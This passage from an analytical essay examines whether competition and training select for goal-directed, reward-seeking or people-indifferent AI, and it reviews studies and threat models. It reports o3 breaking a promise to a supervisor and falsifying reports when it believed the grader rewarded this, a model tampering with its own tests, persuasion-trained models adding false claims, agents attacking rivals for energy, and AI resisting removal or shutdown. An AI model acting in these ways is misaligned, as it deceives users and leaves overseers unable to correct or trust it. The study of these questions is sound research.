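The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming in a straight line and then tumbling to face a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, which is enough to move it towards the food. It also swims towards methyl-aspartate, a chemical that triggers its food sensor but that it can't digest. Evolution fixed the link between the chemical signal and food, and a single cell can't revise it.

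A chess program compares the outcomes of possible moves and replies, picks the line that ends best, and searches again when the opponent plays an unexpected move. That makes it goal-directed, though only within chess. An agent arranging a conference has a much wider range of actions. If the hotel cancels, it can try other hotels, move the date or ask the speakers to appear by video, because it chooses each step by its effect on the conference.

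Goal-directedness is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on whether a system compares outcomes, how many kinds of obstacle it can get around, and how long it pursues the same outcome. Duration matters a great deal for AI, since a chess program's goal ends with the game. Selection can favour systems anywhere on this scale. Bacteria have survived for billions of years near the bottom of it, much as ants have thrived without being clever.

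### Preferences that lose money

One argument that competition produces goals starts from inconsistent preferences. Suppose a company's purchasing agent prefers cloud provider A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $100 to switch to a provider it likes better. If the agent is using C, a broker can move it to B, then to A, then back to C, charging $100 for each switch. The agent has then lost $300 for nothing, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

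The company would soon replace that agent. An agent that no such scheme can exploit, and that meets some further conditions, acts as if it gave every outcome a score and chose the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Economists call this maximising expected utility. According to this argument, if competition keeps removing inconsistencies, the remaining agents will behave as if they were pursuing a single well-defined goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions this as a possible reason to model advanced AI agents as expected utility maximisers, but he is sceptical of it.

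His scepticism seems justified. Competition removes an inconsistency only if somebody can find it and profit from it. If no broker offers the purchasing agent the full circle of trades, the agent loses nothing by having inconsistent preferences, and fixing them would take effort for no benefit.

An agent can also avoid exploitation without ranking all its options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the critics Tarsney cites, argued in 2023 that it can do so by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, but would prefer either job with a bonus to the same job without one. It could swap Paris with a bonus for Rome. It would lose out only if it then swapped Rome for Paris without the bonus, and Thornley's rule forbids that swap because the agent has already turned down Paris with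 the bonus.

A system can be perfectly consistent without having a goal. A program that refuses every offer, for example, can't lose money to a broker. An economist could describe it as maximising refusals, but that description wouldn't help us predict what the program does. So the argument from exploitation gives some reason to expect systems that already care about outcomes to be coherent, but it doesn't explain why selection would make systems care about outcomes.

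### Wentworth's selection theorems

The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2021 that arguments of this type belong to a larger family, which he called selection theorems. Such a theorem would show what kind of agent to expect from a selection process, such as evolution, training or a market, across a wide range of environments. Wentworth is especially interested in an agent's internal structure, including whether it contains a model of the world and something that works as a goal, and how the two connect.

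A theorem about which behaviour survives does not necessarily explain what produces that behaviour. In the results on long-run growth, for example, the surviving lineages of annual plants behave as if they were maximising their long-run growth rate, but no seed is maximising anything. Someone who saw only the numbers might credit the plants with a goal that no part of them has, and could make the same mistake about an AI system.

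Wentworth has also pointed out that committees can avoid exploitation. For example, an AI system might have one part that tries to cut a factory's spending and another that tries to prevent accidents, each able to veto any change. A broker can't lead this system through a series of changes that returns it to where it started, because one part would veto a change along the way. Yet the whole system has no single goal. Selection against exploitable agents could therefore leave quite different designs, including some very unlike the paperclip maximiser.

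### What an adaptable agent has to know

The most rigorous results so far concern agents' knowledge of the world. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that keeps choosing well after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

For example, suppose the lights in a hospital usually flicker shortly before a power failure, and an agent starts the backup generator whenever they do. This works until somebody installs new lights that don't flicker. An agent that copes with this and many similar changes has to distinguish what causes a power failure from what merely tends to come before one. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, and that its decision affects how well things turn out but not the circumstances it responds to.

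This theorem is the closest the mathematics comes to the claim about environmental shocks. But it applies only to agents that do well under a great many possible changes, while selection tests a lineage only against the changes that happen. A lineage can survive all of those through sturdy hardware or luck, and the theorem then implies nothing about what the lineage has learned.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many different multi-step goals. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a series of sub-goals that the robot must achieve in order, and a goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

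Their proof relies on several assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and these chances never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always has at least two actions to choose from.

The agent must be fairly competent. For every goal of depth n or less, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 10%, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often. The agent must also always respond in the same way to the same history and goal.

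In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot will press an unreliable door button a hundred times. It can aim for the door to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent robot has to pick the likelier of the two. If we repeat the choice with 40 in place of 30, then 50, and so on, we can estimate how often the button works from the number at which the robot switches goals, without looking inside the robot.

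If P is the true chance that an action leads to a particular next state, anyone who can question the agent in this way can estimate P with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In words, the guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent handles longer goals and as it fails less often. When n is large and δ is close to zero, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. With a failure rate of 10%, the general formula gives:

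| Depth of goals the agent can handle | Largest error for an event with a 50% chance | Largest error for an event with a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sub-goals | 24 percentage points | 6.6 percentage points |
| 101 sub-goals | 7.5 percentage points | 2.1 percentage points |
| 1,001 sub-goals | 2.4 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |

The column for rare events is a problem for anyone who expects selection to produce foresight about disasters. An agent that handles a hundred sub-goals in a row has to know quite accurately what usually happens, but this guarantee still allows it to treat a 2% shock as impossible. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an agent may not need to learn about unlikely transitions, though it might well know more than the guarantee requires.

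They also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need not contain any such model, even if they perform perfectly. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best now, so its choices carry almost no information about the probabilities involved. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result for long tasks to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain a world model. The link between handling long tasks and having a world model therefore looks fairly robust.

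### A model of the world is not a goal

A system can predict well without pursuing any outcome, as weather forecasting systems do. Both theorems show what knowledge an agent must have if somebody has already set it to work on a goal. They don't show that a system with that knowledge will acquire a goal.

The 2025 theorem even seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its agent receives its goal from outside, along with its observations of the world, and does well at any goal up to a certain depth. It will help open the door or help keep it shut, depending on the request. If selection favours this kind of generality, it favours systems that can adopt and drop almost any goal, which is different from having a goal of their own.

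Still, the results matter for how dangerous such systems could be, because a system that can predict the effects of its actions needs very little more to pursue a goal. A person can supply the rest with a one-sentence instruction, or training might supply it by accident.

### What buyers want from an agent

Tarsney thinks it is debatable whether every sufficiently capable AI system must be an agent, but likely that people will choose to build agents anyway. A language model on its own isn't very agentic. When a developer connects it to software that carries out its plans and returns the results, the model can do work that a company would otherwise pay a person to do.

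The length of that work is growing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

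The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under each way of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic scoring, so customers may be less impressed than the test results suggest.

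Long tasks allow selection to favour agents that correct their mistakes, because small errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error only 37% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the figure rises to 90%. To repair an error, it has to compare its work so far with the intended result, and then find another way to get there. A customer who keeps whichever agent finishes the most jobs is therefore selecting for goal-directed behaviour, even without thinking about goals. I find this more persuasive than the argument from exploitation, because it relies on a pressure that already exists.

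### A goal that ends with the job

An agent may need a goal only until it finishes its task. This fits Drexler's picture of AI as a resource that people direct. Thousands of copies of one model may be running at once, one fixing a payroll program and another planning a holiday, and each copy's goal comes from its instructions. A copy that kept working on the payroll problem after its owner had moved on to other work would be a nuisance. Customers would also have reason to avoid a model that diverted effort from their work to a project of its own.

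So the market seems to select for persistence within a job and against persistence beyond it. This reply is strong for jobs that end, but less so for open-ended ones such as keeping a shop profitable, where the best agent may be one that remembers last year and prepares for next year. The distinction also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If METR's doubling time held, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028. A goal that lasts a year may be enough to cause most of the trouble that people worry about, including an interest in not being switched off halfway through.

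What buyers want also isn't the whole story, because training may already have produced a goal that nobody ordered.

### How pleasing the grader spreads during training

Training rewards what a model does, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. Nobody could see the difference as long as running to the right led to the coin.

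A team at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a similar ambiguity in language models. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores what the model produces. A model whose goal is to do what its developers want will usually behave just like one whose goal is a high score, so more training on the same tasks can't distinguish them. The team therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

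The researchers first trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a world where, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what the grader and users liked, never how AI models behave, so that the models would have no behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the marks that the grader preferred according to its documents, it was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

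The team did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They set the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs, and tested three features of coding style. This required training 36 separate copies of each version. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions favored the grader more strongly than earlier ones, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems and weaker on some longer ones.

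Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tried honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
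| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it thought the grader valued honesty, and far less honest when it thought the grader did not. If honesty had been tested only when the model thought the grader valued it, the extra training would have looked like an improvement. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

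Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in a way that led it to tamper with the tests of its own code. On one feature of coding style, the trained model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

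The main evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. For now, it is safest to conclude only that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, not that it usually does.

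### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to please the grader, more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

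Training on more kinds of task weakens specialised tricks but not the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a training run has 100,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in at most 10,000 attempts. If developers spread the same attempts over a thousand kinds, that maximum falls to 100. The general strategy can earn a reward in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

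*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy model, finds that even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough. The rarer the tendency is at the start, the more variety is needed, following an approximate power law. Developers usually add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks, but the result suggests that this could also favor reasoning about reward.

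This is the closest parallel in AI to the claim that selection favours general drives over particular ones, and it partly supports lumpenspace, who expected narrow goals to lose out. But sincerely trying to do what the user wants, like pleasing the grader, is a strategy that could succeed in every environment where graders judge accurately. OpenAI reports that mixing a small amount of training on truthfulness and similar traits into a larger run improved a model's behaviour on dozens of tests in unrelated areas, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to steer the model towards harm. Varied environments may select for a general strategy without determining which one.

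### Habits and lasting goals

A habit in the strict sense is a fixed response, such as always skipping a test that the code is likely to fail. The late version of o3 had more than a habit, because its behaviour changed when the researchers changed only its beliefs about the grader. In its written reasoning, it also sometimes considered the conflict and decided in the grader's favour. This behaviour is goal-directed by the definition that separates the chess program from the thermostat.

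Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights or gaining influence later. The second kind would be the influence-seeker that Christiano fears. Their experiment can't be used to tell the two apart, since both do what they think the grader rewards, so it leaves open whether the goal of winning approval would last.

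The evidence fits a more modest description, in which each copy of the model tries to please whoever is scoring its current task, and that aim ends with the task. A disposition in the weights persists across tasks and produces the same short-lived goal each time. Hunger is somewhat similar, since it returns every day in animals that have no lifelong plan to eat. Training has selected for this disposition, and every copy and successor built on those weights may inherit it. Thousands of copies could then cheat in the same way without any of them having a goal that lasts beyond its task.

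An experiment could look for longer-lasting goals by offering a model influence over how graders score later tasks in return for accepting a low score on its current one. A model whose only goal is a high score on the current task should refuse, while one with longer-lasting goals would have a reason to accept.

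## Whether survival requires disregard for people

A model that tries to please whoever is scoring its current task need not have any lasting attitude to people. But if selection does eventually produce AI systems with lasting goals, the danger depends on the last of the three claims, that the surviving goals will be hostile or indifferent to people.

One objection is that a system that cares about people has as much reason to survive as one that doesn't. An AI lineage devoted to vaccinating children can't vaccinate anyone after a power failure has wiped it out or a rival has taken its computers. So it has the same reasons as a paperclip maximiser to forecast power failures, keep spare copies and watch its rivals. Selection will favour the paperclip maximiser only if caring about people uses up resources or rules out actions that would help a system survive.

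### Keeping a goal and acting on it

Futurists have considered an extreme version of this, in which two civilisations race to settle other galaxies. One wants to fill the worlds it reaches with happy people, and the other only wants to expand. The first can keep up with its rival by putting off building homes, which would slow it down. It can send out self-copying probes just as fast, and turn to making people happy once there are no more galaxies to reach.

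Until then, the two kinds of probe differ only in a stored instruction. A probe would already need a vast amount of data on navigation and engineering, so the instruction might add a billionth to its memory. Most of its mass would be fuel, engines and shielding, so the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. These figures are guesses, but even if the slowdown were a million times larger, the probe would fall behind by only 10,000 light years, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

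This race has an end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A handicap therefore need not be decisive, as it eventually would be in an endless race. Probes could also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals should mutate far less than genes do. The plan still requires a lot of patience, and the civilisation must be able to defend its worlds once it stops expanding.

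For AI lineages on Earth, the example suggests that keeping a goal takes almost no resources, while acting on it may take a lot. A lineage can postpone building a paradise, but people alive today need clean water this year. A lineage that put off all consideration for people until it had beaten its rivals would meanwhile behave like one that was indifferent to them, and there might be nobody left to help by the time it won.

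### Copying what rivals do

Christiano makes a more general version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one and gain about as much. He means flexible influence, like money or computing power, that its owner can later use for any purpose. If the AI invests in chip factories, people with trustworthy AI systems of their own can invest in them too. People who start with 90% of the world's resources should then end up with about 90% of the influence. Christiano offers this as a premise for other arguments, not as a forecast.

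AI systems that care about people could lose to ones that don't in several ways. Clicks are easy to count, so developers can train an AI to maximise them more easily than to make people's lives go well, and AI systems with easily measured goals may work better. An AI that cares about people also has to make sure they have food, air and protection, and a rival could threaten them to extract concessions from it. That threat wouldn't work on an indifferent AI. A system that won't lie or break promises has fewer tactics available, and one that stops to consider whether its plan is right may act later than its rivals.

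People's mistakes could also be a handicap. In the discussion of the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's mistaken wishes will do worse than one that plans freely. Christiano replied that he meant very broad wishes, such as making money and keeping the user in control of it, which leave the planning to the AI. Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow wishes when he argued that such an AI is safe and broad ones when he argued that it is competitive. Christiano did worry that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

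The hardest exception is a system that values growth for its own sake. It might burn all of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% sooner. Neither a kind civilisation nor a paperclip maximiser could copy that strategy without using up the resources it wanted for its own goals.

Some of these disadvantages arise only once, which makes them a much smaller problem than those that return in every generation. For example, Christiano says that an AI that cares more than people do about the distant future will end up with more influence over it, but he regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change how the competition works afterwards.

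### When caring slows growth

Suppose two AI lineages are identical except that one grows 1% less per generation because it cares about people. It might leave a town's river alone, for instance, or tell customers the truth when a lie would sell more. After 100 generations it will be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, of its rival's size. After 500 it will be under 1%. With Lo and Zhao's generation lengths, those periods are 25 to 100 years and 125 to 500 years. (The same arithmetic lets a trader who reinvests slightly more overtake one with better beliefs.)

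The result changes a great deal with the size and timing of the handicap:

| Effect of caring on growth | Size relative to rival after 100 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less in every generation | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.01% less in every generation | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10% less, but only in the first generation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nothing for 400 generations, then 1% less in each | 1.00 | 0.37 |
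| 1% less in every generation, but customers' preference adds 2% | 2.65 | 131 |

The caring lineage can grow even as its share falls. If the rival grows by 5% per generation, the caring lineage grows by nearly 4%, and after 100 generations it is about 48 times its original size. It begins to shrink only when computing power or energy stops growing and lineages can gain resources only by taking them from others.

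A one-off handicap is much less serious than a recurring one. If a laboratory spends a year inventing a way to make its models considerate, and every later model inherits the result without further work, the laboratory falls a year behind but no further. Some kinds of care may work like this, but others clearly don't. Leaving a river undrained, for example, means resisting the temptation to drain it every year.

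Customers can offset the handicap if they prefer considerate systems. In the 1% example, the caring lineage keeps pace once this preference adds slightly more than 1% to its growth. People can also reward care by restoring helpful systems first after a shock. But customers mostly reward good treatment of themselves. A company that buys cheap computing from a data centre may never hear how the town downstream is affected, so I expect the market to protect customers fairly well and everyone else badly, unless the law protects them.

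Nobody has measured how much growth an AI lineage gives up by caring about people, and the amount may vary a lot between industries. So the compounding argument is a good reason to worry about small recurring handicaps, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

### What competition might strip away

Bostrom described where such handicaps could lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future in which minds run as software and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they hand more and more of their thinking to more efficient specialised programs, until the economy is thriving but nobody in it is conscious. In another, they stay conscious but work all the time, because minds that spend time on play, art or friendship lose out to minds that don't. He presents these as possibilities, and argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy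 that changes which traits help a mind to multiply.

Such a policy could be a tax rather than a ban. In the 1% example, a tax that reduced the indifferent lineage's growth by 1% per generation would keep the two growing at the same rate. The tax would have to apply everywhere, though, or the indifferent lineage could move to a country without it.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before, with the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen to give up hunting and gathering.

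Competition seems weaker today, which leaves societies freer to make disadvantageous choices. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. Assadi warns that this freedom may not last. Technology currently changes too fast for selection to settle on the practices that work best with it, and most people have far more wealth than they need to survive. If technology stopped improving and populations grew until they were poor again, societies would have less room for such choices.

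He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Strong agreements between states or other powers could do the same.
- If defence were much easier than attack, each community could live as it liked without fear of conquest.

If preventing an evolutionary future requires at least one of these, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that none of them happens. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, if the earlier ones fail, must put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they would need to give each about a 79% chance. This is a useful check on optimism, but an evolutionary future isn't bad by definition, and Assadi leaves open how bad it would be. He also warns that trying to prevent one may increase other risks. A world government strong enough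 to stop competition could be a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

Defences also have to be very strong to solve the compounding problem. If the caring lineage can hold out against rivals up to ten times its size, a 1% handicap puts it in danger after about 230 generations instead of immediately. Only a defence that worked against a rival of any size would protect it permanently.

Agreements can end a race that everyone in it dislikes, such as an arms race between countries that would rather spend the money on schools, but they can't satisfy a system that values growth for its own sake and so wants the race to continue. People would have to stop anyone from building such a system, or contain it while it was still weak.

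### When people are the danger

So far, disregard for people has spread only as a by-product of something else, such as cheaper computing. In one special case, selection works directly against what people want, because people are the danger a lineage has to survive.

Pesticide resistance is a familiar example. A farmer sprays a field, and nearly all the insects die. A few survive because of an inherited trait that protects them, and most of the next generation descends from those few. After enough seasons, the spray hardly works. The farmer's spraying has selected for resistant insects, even though the insects have no plan and no understanding of the farmer.

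Removing what we dislike doesn't always backfire like this. Friendly dog breeds, for example, survive by being what people want. Insects can't do this because the farmer wants none at all, so any that survive do so against the farmer's wishes.

AI systems could be in either position. Suppose a company has 1,000 models, of which 100 lie to customers, and its tests catch 90 of the liars. Withdrawing those 90 cuts the share of liars from 10% to about 1%. The tests can't catch the remaining 10, which is a real concern, but the 900 honest models make up nearly the whole population and can take over the withdrawn models' work.

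Suppose 1,000 copies of a harmful program are spreading without permission, and people want to remove them all. Ten have an inherited trait that protects them completely, and each clean-up removes 90% of the rest. After three clean-ups, only about 11 copies are left, but 10 of them have the trait. If the survivors multiply again, the next clean-up will remove very few of them. Müller and colleagues had this danger in mind when they compared clean-ups with antibiotics.

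Some of the methods farmers use to slow insecticide resistance may also work against escaped programs. Farmers leave part of a field unsprayed so that ordinary insects survive and interbreed with the resistant ones, which dilutes the resistance. Programs don't interbreed, but they compete for hardware, so an escaped program would have less room to spread if well-defended, obedient systems already occupied most of it. Resistance also often slows an insect's growth, and resistant insects become rarer when the spraying stops. Once clean-ups ended, a program that devoted resources to surviving them might likewise lose to one that didn't. That wouldn't help people much if both programs were harmful.

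### The dispute over indifferent AI

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect selection to work against AI that ignores people. *AI Survival Stories*, their paper, considers several ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. In one, such systems exist but have no reason to destroy us, perhaps because they care only about mathematics or exploring space. They doubt that this would last. If a laboratory built a brilliant AI that immediately left Earth without harming anyone, its engineers would then try to build one that people could use. Laboratories would keep trying until they had an AI that stayed.

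Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that laboratories would select against indifferent AI systems, but points out that this is dangerous only if the remaining systems go on to destroy humanity. He adds that laboratories have a much stronger incentive to avoid building systems that want to destroy us. I think he is right. Cappelen and colleagues use "indifference" to mean having no goal of destroying humanity, even as a means to something else. Laboratories would select against a different kind of indifference, which is a lack of interest in our requests. A helpful assistant takes an interest in our requests and also has no wish to destroy us.

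Laboratories would certainly try to avoid building a system that wanted to kill everybody, but they have much less incentive to avoid one that slowly harms people who aren't their customers.

In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne address Svarc's other objections but not this point about selection. One objection is that conflict need not end in destruction, since countries have had conflicting goals for centuries and most of the weaker ones still exist. They reply that peace between countries relies partly on deterrence, which works only if each side can hurt the other, and people may be unable to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, the period at issue, wars between countries could themselves threaten humanity with extinction.

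The response adds that how people treat AI systems could matter, because a system that wants to preserve itself is more likely to do something catastrophic if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. Unlike pesticide resistance, which spreads without the insects understanding anything, this mechanism requires each AI to understand its situation and decide to act. The two mechanisms could reinforce each other, since a harsh policy of removal might both select for systems that are hard to remove and give intelligent systems a reason to resist.

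In reply to another critic, Cappelen and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each powerful AI system has a 60% chance of sharing our goals. If there is only one system, people have a 60% chance of a good future. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about 60% of them will share our goals and should get about 60% of the resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 60% to a 60% chance of getting everything. But Cappelen and colleagues note that the systems that share our goals might be less capable, which would weaken their bargaining position. If those systems also grew 1% more slowly per generation, their share would fall to about 35% after 100 generations and about 1% after 500. The bargain would be safe only if it still held after one side had become much weaker.

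### Useful power and chosen harm

The argument about instrumental goals gives another reason an AI might disregard people. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal might take power from us. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims within this argument. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue it. The third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

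Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Svarc makes a similar point about parents, who need some power to look after their children but don't always benefit from more. So an AI might want computing power and still be unwilling to ruin a town to get it.

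Competition could narrow this gap. In a town where nobody ever catches bank robbers, and where richer people have more children, who inherit their attitudes, Thorstad's scruples would be a recurring disadvantage and robbers would gradually become more common. If the town had good police, the robbers would be in prison and the scruples would be an advantage. His reply therefore works well against the claim that any intelligent agent will seize power, but less well against the claim that selection will favour agents that do.

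Thorstad also argues that an AI's goals would have to be badly wrong, not just slightly wrong, to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea has a faulty goal, but it doesn't threaten humanity. A threatening AI would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed that concern.

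He doubts that modern AI systems will go wrong to that extent. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests that a badly worded instruction need not lead to disaster. The refusal is weaker evidence of how a model will behave, because a model can give the right answer to a moral question and still act badly when it has something to gain, as o3 did when it broke its promise to a supervisor.

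Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that AI systems will tend to seek power. He tests it by asking what a rational agent would probably do if its goals were chosen at random, and finds some truth in it. But often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, an AI choosing between running a shipping company and a newspaper might prefer either, depending on its goals.

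The prediction becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any goal would favour an option that let the agent bring about whatever it liked. However, Tarsney's agents have random goals. Training and selection shape the goals of real AI systems, and may give them a strong aversion to taking such power.

An AI lineage about to defeat its last serious rival might be in this position. After its victory, caring about people would no longer put it at a competitive disadvantage. How it treated them would depend on what goals it still had and whether it had kept any concern for people during the contest.

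## What AI agents do when they compete or run short of resources

Since 2025, several teams have made AI agents compete for customers, energy or computer memory. Most of these experiments show how an existing model responds to competition. Only a few test selection, which requires agents to differ in inherited traits and leave different numbers of successors. The market simulated by Pilgrim and colleagues is one example.

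### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant of the method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The variant gave these results:

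| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

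False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The relative increases can look large because false claims were rare to begin with. Qwen's false posts rose by 189%, from 17 to 48 in every 1,000.

The abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes, which comes from Llama, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which comes from Qwen. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

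The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. But nobody in the experiment received the product, so no customer could return one that didn't match the pitch, such as a watch case falsely described as silicone. If sellers depended on repeat customers, some of the lies that won a single sale might reduce later sales.

The study's main weakness is that it compares trained models only with untrained ones. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead while winning almost no extra customers, so the training itself, rather than customers' preferences, may have caused some of the change. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from training alone.

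Selection here was among messages during the training of a single model, much as in the experiments on reward-seeking. No model was copied more than another. The audience was simulated, but the same behaviour could harm real customers and voters.

### Starving agents on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures foraging for food. Agents moved around a grid, used energy with every step and died when it ran out. The prompt mentioned that they could kill other agents and take their energy, but it didn't tell them to survive.

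In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave away energy in 83% of trials.

GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its original aggression may have reflected a survival instinct rather than game-playing. A simpler reading is that the model was acting out whatever scene the prompt described. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. With so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

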